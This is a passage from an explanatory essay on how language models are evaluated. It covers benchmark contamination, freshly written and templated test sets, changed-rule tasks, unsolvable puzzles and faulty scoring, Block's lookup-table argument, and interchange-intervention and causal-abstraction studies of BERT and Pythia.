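| MBPP | short programming exercises | semantic duplicates of every item |
| CodeForces | competition programming | semantic duplicates of 76% of items |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | exact copies of at least 49.5% of items |
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning about stories | none |

Olmo 3's developers had already cleaned their data in the standard way, and have since removed the ZebraLogic copies. No single standard method caught more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates. All the methods together caught 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

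The CodeForces figure is less reliable than the one for MBPP. In a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. If its errors were independent, that rate would produce at least one false duplicate among 100 candidates for nearly every problem. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which must have removed many errors, but their claim that 76% is a lower bound depends on how many remain. For MBPP, about 40% of the close matches were duplicates, far more than errors at this rate would produce.

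To see whether duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each of three benchmarks (MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR) and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% with either exact or semantic duplicates. Training on texts that merely resembled the MuSR items changed little. Accuracy on True Detective, a related benchmark, stayed near 28%. The researchers call this pattern *shallow generalization*, because the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. However, semantic duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, and the gain on MBPP carried over to another programming benchmark, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%.

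They also tried a duplication rate closer to what they had found in Olmo 3's data, about 4 duplicates of a given item per 10,000 training examples. Three models each trained on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. On the other 125 items, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data. The rate is realistic for a single item, but all 125 items had duplicates at once, so one training example in twenty was a MuSR problem and the models got a lot of practice at one kind of task. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. Olmo 3 also scores close to chance on True Detective, so its flat score there is weak evidence that the gains did not transfer.

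A semantic duplicate in the training data may not make a test invalid. Flattening a list, for example, is a standard programming exercise, and having done it before isn't considered cheating. The experiments suggest that a score on a benchmark with such duplicates often resembles a score on an i.i.d. split, even though nobody deliberately split the data that way. Such a score can support a claim about average performance on similar problems, but it is weak evidence of a general ability to reason.

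Corpus search can show that an item is in the data, but it cannot show that the data suffice to answer an item that is absent, because nobody can write down a composition tree for everything on the web. It also works only on models with open data. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since people could check it only because its data are open.

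### Testing usefulness instead

One objection to all this work is that developers need not aim for generalization to new kinds of input, because they can train a model on every common task until few users ask for anything unfamiliar. The clerk who handles only numbers ending in "one" to "nine" likewise loses nothing by relying on the second even/odd model. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this objection as valid, but they ask developers who take this route to say so, and they doubt that even perfect coverage would be equivalent to generalization in practice.

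Saha and Choudhury (2025), in *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*, give more concrete reasons for doubt. Nobody can list all the problems users will bring, so nobody knows where a model that relies on memory will fail. The world also changes, and no developer can keep adding everything new to a model's memory. But they don't expect corpus searches or new datasets to solve the problem. They cite projections that language models will have used all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032, after which it will be nearly impossible to guarantee that a test is unseen.

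They propose testing whether a model can predict what particular people will do. Let $p(b \mid g)$ be the probability that members of a group $g$ choose $b$, and let $q(b \mid g)$ be the model's estimate of it. The measure of failure is the difference between the model's cross-entropy and the true entropy:

$$-\sum_b p(b \mid g)\log q(b \mid g) + \sum_b p(b \mid g)\log p(b \mid g) = \sum_b p(b \mid g)\log\frac{p(b \mid g)}{q(b \mid g)}$$

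This is zero only if the model's estimates are exactly right. As the group narrows, for example from all women aged 25 to 30 to people who have watched the same ten films, behaviour becomes more predictable, and the predictions of a model that generalizes well should improve too. In the experiments, a model received a list of 50 films or pieces of music and had to recommend ten for a described group. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini and the small Llama-3.1-8B, though all three could improve a lot.

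The experiments are subject to the problem they address. They use MovieLens and a last.fm dataset, both public for years before these models were trained, so the models may have seen some of the choices they had to predict. Success at recommending films is also little evidence that a model can check a contract. A test of whether a model is useful for a task needs inputs from that task, and even then it measures only average performance over those inputs.

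### Words that the model cannot have seen

The COGS test with "hedgehog" assumes that the word appeared in the network's training data only as a subject. For a model pretrained on the web, it almost certainly appeared as an object too. Najoung Kim and colleagues therefore replaced such words before training T5 on COGS. In one version they used letter strings like "bahufowu", after checking that these did not occur in T5's pretraining text. In another they added new symbols to T5's vocabulary. T5's accuracy on the generalization set fell from 83% to between 64% and 69% with the letter strings, and to 32% at best with the new symbols. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extends the experiment and confirms that pretrained models do much worse after the replacement, while models without pretraining do not.

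Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated how well pretrained models generalize, but their control suggests a more complicated explanation. In this control, they tested the replaced words in the same position as in the training data, which requires no generalization to a new position. The table gives T5's accuracy on the lexical cases.

| Withheld words | Word in the position seen in training | Word in a new position |
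|---|---|---|
| real English words | 97% | 96% |
| letter strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| new symbols with random starting values | 79% | 37% |

With letter strings, T5 did no worse in the new position than in the familiar one. It evidently has trouble with strange strings wherever they occur, so its lower score doesn't suggest that it had relied on having seen hedgehogs as objects. Only the new symbols produced a large gap between the positions. They are also a less natural test, because users don't add symbols to a model's vocabulary, whereas they may well type an unknown name, which the model splits into familiar pieces.

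Models sometimes succeed with new symbols. Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, added two new words to BERT and two related models: "thax" for a substance or object that someone sprays or loads, and "gorx" for the place where it ends up. The models learned the words from 12 sentences of a single type, such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door". Training changed only the vectors of the two words, so any knowledge of how English sentences relate to one another had to come from pretraining. The tests covered 78 constructions, including questions, passives and sentences like "It was the thax that the gorx was sprayed with". The models preferred the right word in 81% to 89% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

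In a second experiment, Wilson and colleagues invented a verb with unusual preferences about its subjects and objects. The models learned these preferences and applied them in yes-or-no questions, which keep the nouns in the same order, but did poorly on ordinary passives, which reverse it. The models had apparently learned the passive for particular verbs, not as a rule that covers any verb. A test with existing verbs could not have shown this, because the pretraining text contains their passives.

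This is the strongest guarantee of novelty available for a pretrained model, but the tester needs access to the model's parameters. If a model is available only through a company's interface, the tester can invent letter strings but cannot check that they are absent from the training text.

### Freshly written problems

Writing new problems is the obvious way to test a closed model. If the model scores lower on them than on a public benchmark, the tester has to show that the new problems aren't simply harder. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took unusual care over this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They built GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K, which is a widely used public set of school arithmetic problems. Hired writers produced 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Reviewers discarded problems that failed a quality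 check or for which a second person got a different answer. The researchers then dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

They checked the match in several ways. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one identified the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

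The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at nearly every size, while the leading models of mid-2024 showed almost no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests that partial memorization was one cause. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an inflated score doesn't mean that a model cannot reason.

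The leading models may have done well because their developers were more careful with the data, or because the models were good enough that having seen the test made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

GSM1k rules out memorization of the exact items, but it doesn't test anything far from the training data. Its writers imitated three example problems from GSM8K, so the new set is close to another draw from the same distribution, and a model that generalizes only shallowly would still do well on it. Any test that relies on dates, such as a programming contest held after a model's training ended, has the same limitation, because a newly worded problem may still use an old idea.

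Test problems also stay private only temporarily. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send their problems to the companies that run them. They kept some problems in reserve in case of a leak and promised to publish the whole set by June 2025.

### Old problems with new numbers

A method that takes less work is to turn existing problems into templates. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with variables, then generated 50 variants of each problem that could be solved with the same steps. The 25 models they tested generally scored lower on the variants than on the originals. For 21 of the models, the original score was more than one standard deviation above the average for the variants. Scores fell more when the numbers were changed than when the names were. They suggested contamination as one explanation,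 and also hypothesized that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

They also stress how much the scores varied. They used 50 sets of questions, each with one variant of the same 100 problems, and Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The variation does show that a model solves some versions of a problem and not others, because a model that solved either every version of a problem or none would get the same score on every set.

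Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, leaving out OpenAI's four. They analysed the results with the model

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_t + bV + c\gamma$$

where $P$ is the probability of a right answer, $a_t$ reflects how easy template $t$ is, and $V$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The term $\gamma$ measures how large the numbers are. It is the sum of their base-10 logarithms, so multiplying one number by ten adds 1. Without the last term, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant difference between variants and originals.

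The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen ranges close to the original values to avoid testing arithmetic. The difference is modest, since the share of numbers below any given value differs by at most 12 percentage points between the two sets, but controlling for it removed half of the remaining significant cases. Five of the eight affected models also showed no significant drop under any of four other prompt formats.

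A non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no drop, and 100 templates is a small sample for detecting a small drop. But the agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them faced the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, most models would show a drop. After the re-evaluation, the evidence for a general effect is weak. The re-evaluation can't be used to defend the reasoning of newer models, because both experiments tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

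This criticism does not cover another part of the original work, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model did worse on such problems, one by more than 65%. Adding eight worked solutions of the same problem with different numbers to the prompt generally did not help.

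Every number in a school problem usually matters, which gives some justification for using the five but also makes doing so a shortcut. The test is fair in a way that a sentiment model's test on neutral sentences was not, because ordinary English determines that a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi, and web-trained models have seen plenty of ordinary English.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

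In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of tasks rather than just the numbers. One of their tasks is addition in base nine, where the digit 9 doesn't exist and 8 + 1 is written 10. A model that has learned how carrying works can adapt the procedure, whereas one that relies on remembered sums will answer 9. GPT-4 and the other models they tested generally did better than chance under the changed rules but clearly worse than under the usual ones.

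A model could also fail because it misunderstood the instruction, so the researchers added simpler questions that check only whether it has understood the changed rule. If a model passes this check but is less accurate in base nine, the drop shows that its accuracy under the usual rules depends partly on practice with those rules and overstates how well it would do under others. The drop doesn't show that the model has no general procedure. Most people would also make more mistakes in base nine, because they would have to suppress a habit.

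### Unsolvable puzzles and limits on output

A test can also be unfair in a wider sense than the 2019 definition, by giving the model no real chance to show what it can do. This was the issue in a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested *reasoning models*, models that write out long intermediate steps before they answer. To avoid contaminated benchmarks, the researchers used puzzles that they could gradually enlarge. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Another was a river crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. Accuracy on each puzzle fell to zero beyond a certain size, which the researchers took as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

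Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had caused many of these failures. A tower of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out every one. With 15 disks that is 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens (words or word pieces) at ten tokens per move, far more than the models could output. Some of the river crossings had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three under these rules. The scorer still counted the models' failure to solve them as errors.

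Both objections are correct for the puzzles they concern, but they don't explain all the failures. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi was already falling at around eight disks, which take only 255 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still had trouble at about eight disks, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages, which supports part of the original finding. The rerun overturned the finding on river crossings, where models succeeded with more than 100 pairs when the puzzle had a solution.

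Even the failures on the Tower of Hanoi are open to interpretation. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves for ten disks in only 36% of attempts. Writing out the moves tests whether a model can follow a long procedure without a mistake, which may matter to someone who wants an assistant to carry out long tasks unaided. But a failure is poor evidence about whether the model knows the procedure. Asking for a short program that prints the moves would test that.

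### Faulty scoring and different harnesses

Scoring can be unfair even when every problem has a solution. In SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, a model repairs faults in real software and test programs check its repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems (27.6%), which models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. The audited problems were not a random sample, so this rate doesn't apply to the rest. Still, about 82 faulty problems could lower a model's score by up to 16 percentage points even if all its repairs were correct.

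The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The benchmark could therefore understate a model's ability on some problems and overstate it on others, and nobody could correct the total score without examining each problem.

The software around a model also affects its score. A *harness* passes inputs to the model, keeps a record of earlier steps and carries out the actions the model chooses. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier steps.

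The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, because the standard harness is the same for all of them. The higher figure is a better guide to what the model can do with its developer's tools. The lower score doesn't show that more than a third of the tasks were beyond the model, because some of the failures came from a limitation of the setup.

### Conditions for a fair test

These cases suggest what a tester should establish before drawing conclusions from a web-trained model's score:

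1. **The tester can say what is new and how anyone knows.** The symbols "thax" and "gorx" were certainly new to BERT. The wording of GSM1k was new, but the type of problem was not.
2. **The new items are no harder in other respects.** People solved GSM1k problems as quickly as the originals, whereas the GSM-Symbolic variants contained larger numbers.
3. **The model has the information it needs.** With base-nine addition, this meant stating the changed rule and checking that the model had understood it.
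4. **Each problem has a solution that fits within the output limit.** Some of the river crossings failed the first part of this condition, and the tallest towers failed the second.
5. **The scorer accepts every correct answer.** Many of the audited SWE-bench problems did not meet this condition.
6. **The tester reports the harness and the prompt with the score.** GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points, and most of the significant drops on GSM-Symbolic disappeared under other prompt formats.

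## Evidence from inside the model

A test can meet these six conditions and still not show how the model reached its answers; the tests of Potts's even/odd models didn't show this either. Philosophers argued about whether outputs can settle such questions long before language models existed, and their dispute bears on how much a long run of right answers can show.

### Block's table of conversations

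In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) considers an improved version of the idea behind this test, that a system is intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he argues, no intelligence.

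The machine's programmers list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which at least one side always replies sensibly. The list is finite because people can type only finitely many strings in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types its fourth. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

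He doesn't require intelligent systems to work as people do. If Martians behaved like us but processed information differently, he would still call them intelligent. He claims only that a system isn't intelligent if it produces its behaviour in certain ways, and that its outputs, actual or potential, cannot rule those ways out.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block raises it himself, starting from an estimate by George Miller that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If $10^{15}$ of them make sense, which Block admits is an arbitrary guess, and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are

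$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations. On the same figures, six sentences already give $10^{90}$ possibilities, more than the usual estimate of $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Block also describes a more economical machine that stores a single reply to each thing the judge might say, so that only the judge's sentences multiply. With 50 of those, it still needs about $10^{750}$ entries.

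Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents make a claim about the concept of intelligence. He adds that a smaller machine might do well enough in practice. It could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and imitate people who get bored and ramble. It could also combine a modest table with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Block concedes that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

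In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out the longest Turing Test a memorizing machine could pass, given the physical limits on storing and transmitting information in space and time. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he puts the limit at no more than a few seconds. In a shorter article for AI researchers, he grants that passing a Turing Test doesn't logically entail intelligence, but argues that it can be statistical evidence for the further conditions that critics demand.

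Shieber's reply is convincing against pure memorization. A language model has a fixed number of parameters, far too few to hold a separate answer to every possible conversation, so passing a long and varied test with unfamiliar items counts against the hypothesis that it works like Block's machine. But the reply relies on a fact about the inside of the system, its limited size. Block similarly argues that opponents who add that an intelligent system must avoid an explosive search have given up the view that only behaviour matters.

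The size limit also rules out very little. It shows that a model that passes a long, varied test must exploit some regularities, but it doesn't show which ones. The lexical overlap shortcut for natural language inference, for example, can be written in a few lines of code without a lookup table. To tell such a shortcut from the intended rule, a tester has to find inputs on which the two give different answers, or examine the model's internals.

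### A study that did both

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, did both with the same model. They studied how negation interacts with word meanings. Since all dancing is moving, "dance" entails "move", but negation reverses the direction of the entailment, so "not move" entails "not dance".

Their dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 examples. They took sentences from the SNLI dataset, such as "The three children are not holding plants", and replaced one noun in each with a broader or narrower one from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In this sentence, "plants" became "flowers". Each original sentence and its altered version make two examples, with each sentence used once as the premise and once as the hypothesis. One example is always an entailment and the other is always neutral, so guessing gives 50%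 accuracy. The replaced noun is in the scope of "not" in 1,202 examples and outside it in the other 1,476. All the nouns also occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain a failure.

Geiger and colleagues first tested four models that had learned the task from SNLI. They then trained each model further on negated examples and tested it on negated examples with different nouns.

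| Model | SNLI | Plain items | Negated items | SNLI after further training | Negated items with new nouns, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW (averages word vectors) | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 65.9% | 95.5% |
| BiLSTM (reads in both directions) | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 56.9% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

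BERT's 2.2% is far below chance, which means it treated the negated items almost like plain ones. It evidently knew that flowers are plants, but it ignored what "not" does to the inference. It had little chance to learn this from its training data, since only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000, but adding it to the training data hardly changed the results. Geiger and colleagues suspected that even those examples don't require this kind of reasoning.

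The further training was therefore meant to fill the gap while still requiring the models to generalize. The researchers swapped one set of nouns in the training examples and a completely different set in the test examples. A model that memorized a label for each pair of nouns under negation would pass a random split but fail this one. The researchers consider the test fair by the 2019 definition, because the models already knew how the test nouns were related and had seen other nouns with the same relations under "not". They chose the amount of further training by inoculation, looking for the best average of the old and new scores.

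All four models passed, but only BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI. Knowledge of word meanings from pretraining was essential. Without any pretraining, BERT scored 62.3% on the negated items and ESIM scored 35.5%. Both did well with pretraining but no SNLI training.

The scores are weaker evidence that the models learned a rule about negation than they first appear. Every example in the further training contained "not", and so did every test example. A model could therefore pass by reversing its answer on every sentence pair of this type, even if it ignored the word "not". ESIM's score on SNLI fell from 87.9% to 56.9%, which shows that the further training harmed its performance on other examples. BERT's score on SNLI held steady, which makes a crude reversal less likely, but the main results do not include the direct check, a score on plain MoNLI items after the further training. The test was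 also narrow. Its 200 examples involved six broad nouns and their subtypes, and "dog" and "building" accounted for 152 of the examples.

Geiger and colleagues call the result weak evidence that the models compute the relation between the nouns, for the more general reason that no formal connection exists between solving a generalization task and having a particular internal structure.

### The algorithm they looked for

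To examine the inside of BERT, they needed a precise hypothesis about what it might be doing. They wrote a short algorithm, INFER, that solves every MoNLI example:

1. Determine how the two nouns are related and store the result in a variable, *lexrel*.
2. If the sentences contain "not", return the reverse of *lexrel*.
3. Otherwise, return *lexrel* itself.

| Noun in premise → noun in hypothesis | Is "not" present? | *lexrel* | Answer |
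|---|---|---|---|
| pug → dog | no | hypothesis noun is broader | entailment |
| dog → pug | no | hypothesis noun is narrower | neutral |
| plants → flowers | yes | hypothesis noun is narrower | entailment |
| flowers → plants | yes | hypothesis noun is broader | neutral |

If BERT works this way, some part of it should hold the value of *lexrel*, and its answer should depend on that part. BERT produces a vector for each word or word piece at each of its 12 layers. The researchers searched only the vectors for the two nouns and for a special symbol at the start of the input, whose final vector determines the answer. With three vectors per layer, they had 36 places to look.

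### What probes can tell

Geiger and colleagues began with *probes*, small classifiers that learn to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about the property. A powerful probe might succeed by memorizing which vector goes with which label, so they used a very small one and also trained it on random labels. A trustworthy probe should do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

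The probes recovered *lexrel* from every place tested except the first two layers of the starting symbol, and INFER's final output from every place except the first four layers of that symbol. So in layers three and four, the starting symbol seemed to carry the relation between the nouns but not yet the answer. This fits a model that computes the relation first and then applies the negation.

The probing result also fits other explanations. Probes could read the relation almost everywhere in BERT, which is little evidence of where BERT uses it, or whether it does. In MoNLI, a broad noun like "dog" in the hypothesis usually goes with one value of *lexrel*, and a narrow noun like "pug" with the other, so a probe could do well just by detecting how general the noun is. As Geiger and colleagues stress, probes show that a vector correlates with a property, not that the property affects the model's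 answer.

### Interchange interventions step by step

To test for such an effect, they changed the vectors. An *interchange intervention* replaces an internal state of the model with the state that another input produces. Take the third row of the table as the base example and the first row as the source. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. BERT processes the base example, "The three children are not holding plants" with "The three children are not holding flowers". It should answer "entailment".
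2. BERT processes the source example, which has "pug" in the premise and "dog" in the hypothesis. The experimenter records the vector at a chosen place, for instance at the hypothesis noun in layer three.
3. BERT processes the base example again, but at that place the experimenter substitutes the recorded vector. The later layers then run as usual.
4. The experimenter makes the corresponding change in INFER, setting *lexrel* to the source's value, "broader", while everything else stays as in the base example. Because the base contains "not", INFER now returns "neutral".
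5. The experimenter compares the two outputs. If BERT also switches to "neutral", the result agrees with the hypothesis that the vector holds *lexrel*. If BERT still answers "entailment", the crucial information must be somewhere else.

A source with the same relation as the base should leave the answer unchanged. For a base example $i$, a source example $j$ and a place $L$ in the network, the hypothesis requires

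$$\text{INFER}_{\,lexrel(i)\to lexrel(j)}(i) = \text{BERT}_{\,L(i)\to L(j)}(i)$$

for every pair of examples in the set to which it applies.

Running all pairs at all 36 places would have taken too much computing time, so Geiger and colleagues tested a random sample of pairs at each place. They then ran every pair at the most promising place, the hypothesis noun in layer three. With 2,678 examples, that came to about 7 million interventions. Next, they used a simple procedure to search for groups of examples in which every intervention agreed with INFER and at least some changed BERT's answer. It found separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

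The four groups together contain 245 examples, or 9% of the dataset. Only about 17,000 of the 7 million interventions took place within a group. Many of the others may also have agreed with INFER, but the researchers did not find a larger group in which every intervention did.

Chance seems unlikely to explain groups of this size. If each intervention had produced a random answer, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would have been below $10^{-8}$. However, this random baseline is easy to exceed, because the outcomes of real interventions are not independent and random. When two examples have the same relation, a swap that has no effect counts as agreement. Swaps that changed BERT's answer as INFER predicted are stronger evidence, and Geiger and colleagues report many of those in each group.

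The researchers conclude that BERT "at least partially embeds" the algorithm. This is a reasonable description of the four groups of examples, in which the vector affects the answer as the variable should. No list of inputs and outputs could have shown this. The largest group contains only 13 of the 69 narrower nouns in MoNLI, which the researchers take as a sign that it covers a coherent area of meaning.

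The coherence could also have a simpler explanation. An early-layer vector at a noun's position probably still holds much of the information that identifies the noun, so swapping the vector may be similar to swapping the noun itself. Among nouns with closely related meanings, that could produce the same pattern of answers even if BERT had no separate representation of the relation.

For the other 91% of the dataset, the experiment doesn't show whether BERT uses INFER or one of its rivals. Geiger and colleagues point out that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, or in only part of a vector, and that their search may have missed larger groups. BERT could reach its 90% accuracy on new nouns by applying INFER in ways they didn't detect, or by using a collection of narrower rules.

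### From whole vectors to causal abstraction

Later work turned this kind of comparison into a general theory called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network's internal states. The theory describes the algorithm as a graph whose nodes hold intermediate values, so the method can handle several variables at once.

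The early methods looked for a variable in a particular set of neurons, as the MoNLI study did with whole vectors. But networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons and use one neuron for several purposes. A newer method, *distributed alignment search*, therefore learns a map $\phi$ that converts a layer's vector $h$ into new coordinates and reserves a block of them, $B$, for the variable. The experimenter swaps only that block and converts the result back:

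$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_B,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

A training procedure adjusts $\phi$ so that the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The experimenter then measures how often they match on new pairs, a rate called *interchange intervention accuracy*. Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to linear maps, in effect rotations of the vector.

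This lets researchers study models much larger than BERT. In 2023, for example, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied it to Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. But the method now uses a learned map, so the experimenter has to ask whether the algorithm is in the network or in the map.

### Maps that do the work themselves

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if $\phi$ may be any reversible map, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no two inputs produce the same vector in any layer and that, for every possible output, each layer has some vector that leads to it.

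These assumptions make the result less surprising. If every input leaves a distinct vector, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from its vector, compute the variable's value and write it into the reserved block. After the swap, the inverse map can return whatever vector makes the later layers produce the output that the algorithm requires. The agreement is then perfect, but the map, rather than the model, has carried out the algorithm.

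Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names are repeated in the same order or in reverse. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes had learned the task. With flexible maps, the algorithm still fitted models of every size, and the fit was perfect even for untrained models with random parameters.

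The result was similar for a small network that had to judge whether two pairs of inputs match, meaning that the inputs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, agreement dropped in the third layer, which an experimenter might have read as evidence about where the network uses each variable, but the drop disappeared with flexible maps. An untrained version of the network reached over 80% agreement. However, an algorithm that merely copies the first input into its variable stayed at around 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they used.

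The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this is justified only if the model encodes the relevant information linearly, and other researchers have found information that is encoded non-linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the linear maps' agreement with the algorithm rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy during training, as one would hope if the method measures the model. But even these maps sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

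This objection doesn't apply directly to MoNLI, where the researchers swapped whole vectors and trained no map. But they did choose one place out of 36 and then search 2,678 examples for groups that fitted the algorithm. Training a map and searching in this way both make it easier for the hypothesis to fit the data. The natural control is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model or on one known to fail the task. If the algorithm fits the control model about equally well, its fit to the trained model is no evidence of what that model has learned.

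A good fit may also fail to single out one explanation. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found that several algorithms can match the same network. An experimenter who tests only one algorithm would not notice the others.

### Explanations need out-of-distribution tests too

Like a behavioural test, an internal experiment generalizes from a sample of inputs. The experimenter runs the model on chosen examples, changes its internal states and draws conclusions from the results. Agreement on new pairs from the same dataset can therefore hide shortcuts, just as accuracy on an i.i.d. split can.

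Sutter and colleagues give an example from the task with the two names. The learned map did well on new sentences that contained familiar names, but when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low. The map had relied on the particular names, although the variable it was supposed to find depends only on their order. They conclude that generalization to unseen inputs should be central to such analyses. The groups in the MoNLI study would need a similar check, with examples not used in the search.

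Interventions produce more results per input than ordinary testing. MoNLI's 2,678 examples gave 2,678 answers in the behavioural test but about 7 million results in the internal one, many of them from combinations of states that no ordinary sentence would produce. Interventions can also distinguish between two models that give the same answers to every sentence in the dataset. However, the 7 million results are not independent of each other, since they all involve the same few nouns. If BERT processes verbs differently, no intervention on these examples would reveal it.

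The largest model in Sutter and colleagues' experiments has 410 million parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Their proof covers larger networks that meet its assumptions, but the experiments don't show how well linear maps would work on networks of that size. An outsider who can use a model only through a company's interface cannot run an interchange intervention on it.

### Does trust require an explanation?

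Potts looks to internal analysis for guarantees that behavioural tests cannot give. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues nearly the opposite, that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, while being able to understand how it works inside (interpretability) is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Shen treats an AI system as a tool, a function $f$ from inputs to outputs. To trust it is to expect it to fulfil a *contract*, which specifies the inputs that matter, $\mathcal{P}$, the tasks by which to judge the outputs, $\mathcal{T}_i$, and a criterion of success, $\mathcal{S}$. The question for a user is how probable success is, given the evidence $\mathcal{B}$ about the system's behaviour:

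$$P\big(\mathcal{S}(f, \{\mathcal{T}_i\}, \mathcal{P}) = 1 \mid \mathcal{B}\big)$$

The argument for sufficiency is that someone who can run the model on any data and score it on any task can collect evidence of this kind, so the additional access needed to see inside the model cannot be necessary. Shen points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients learn to trust their pacemakers over time.

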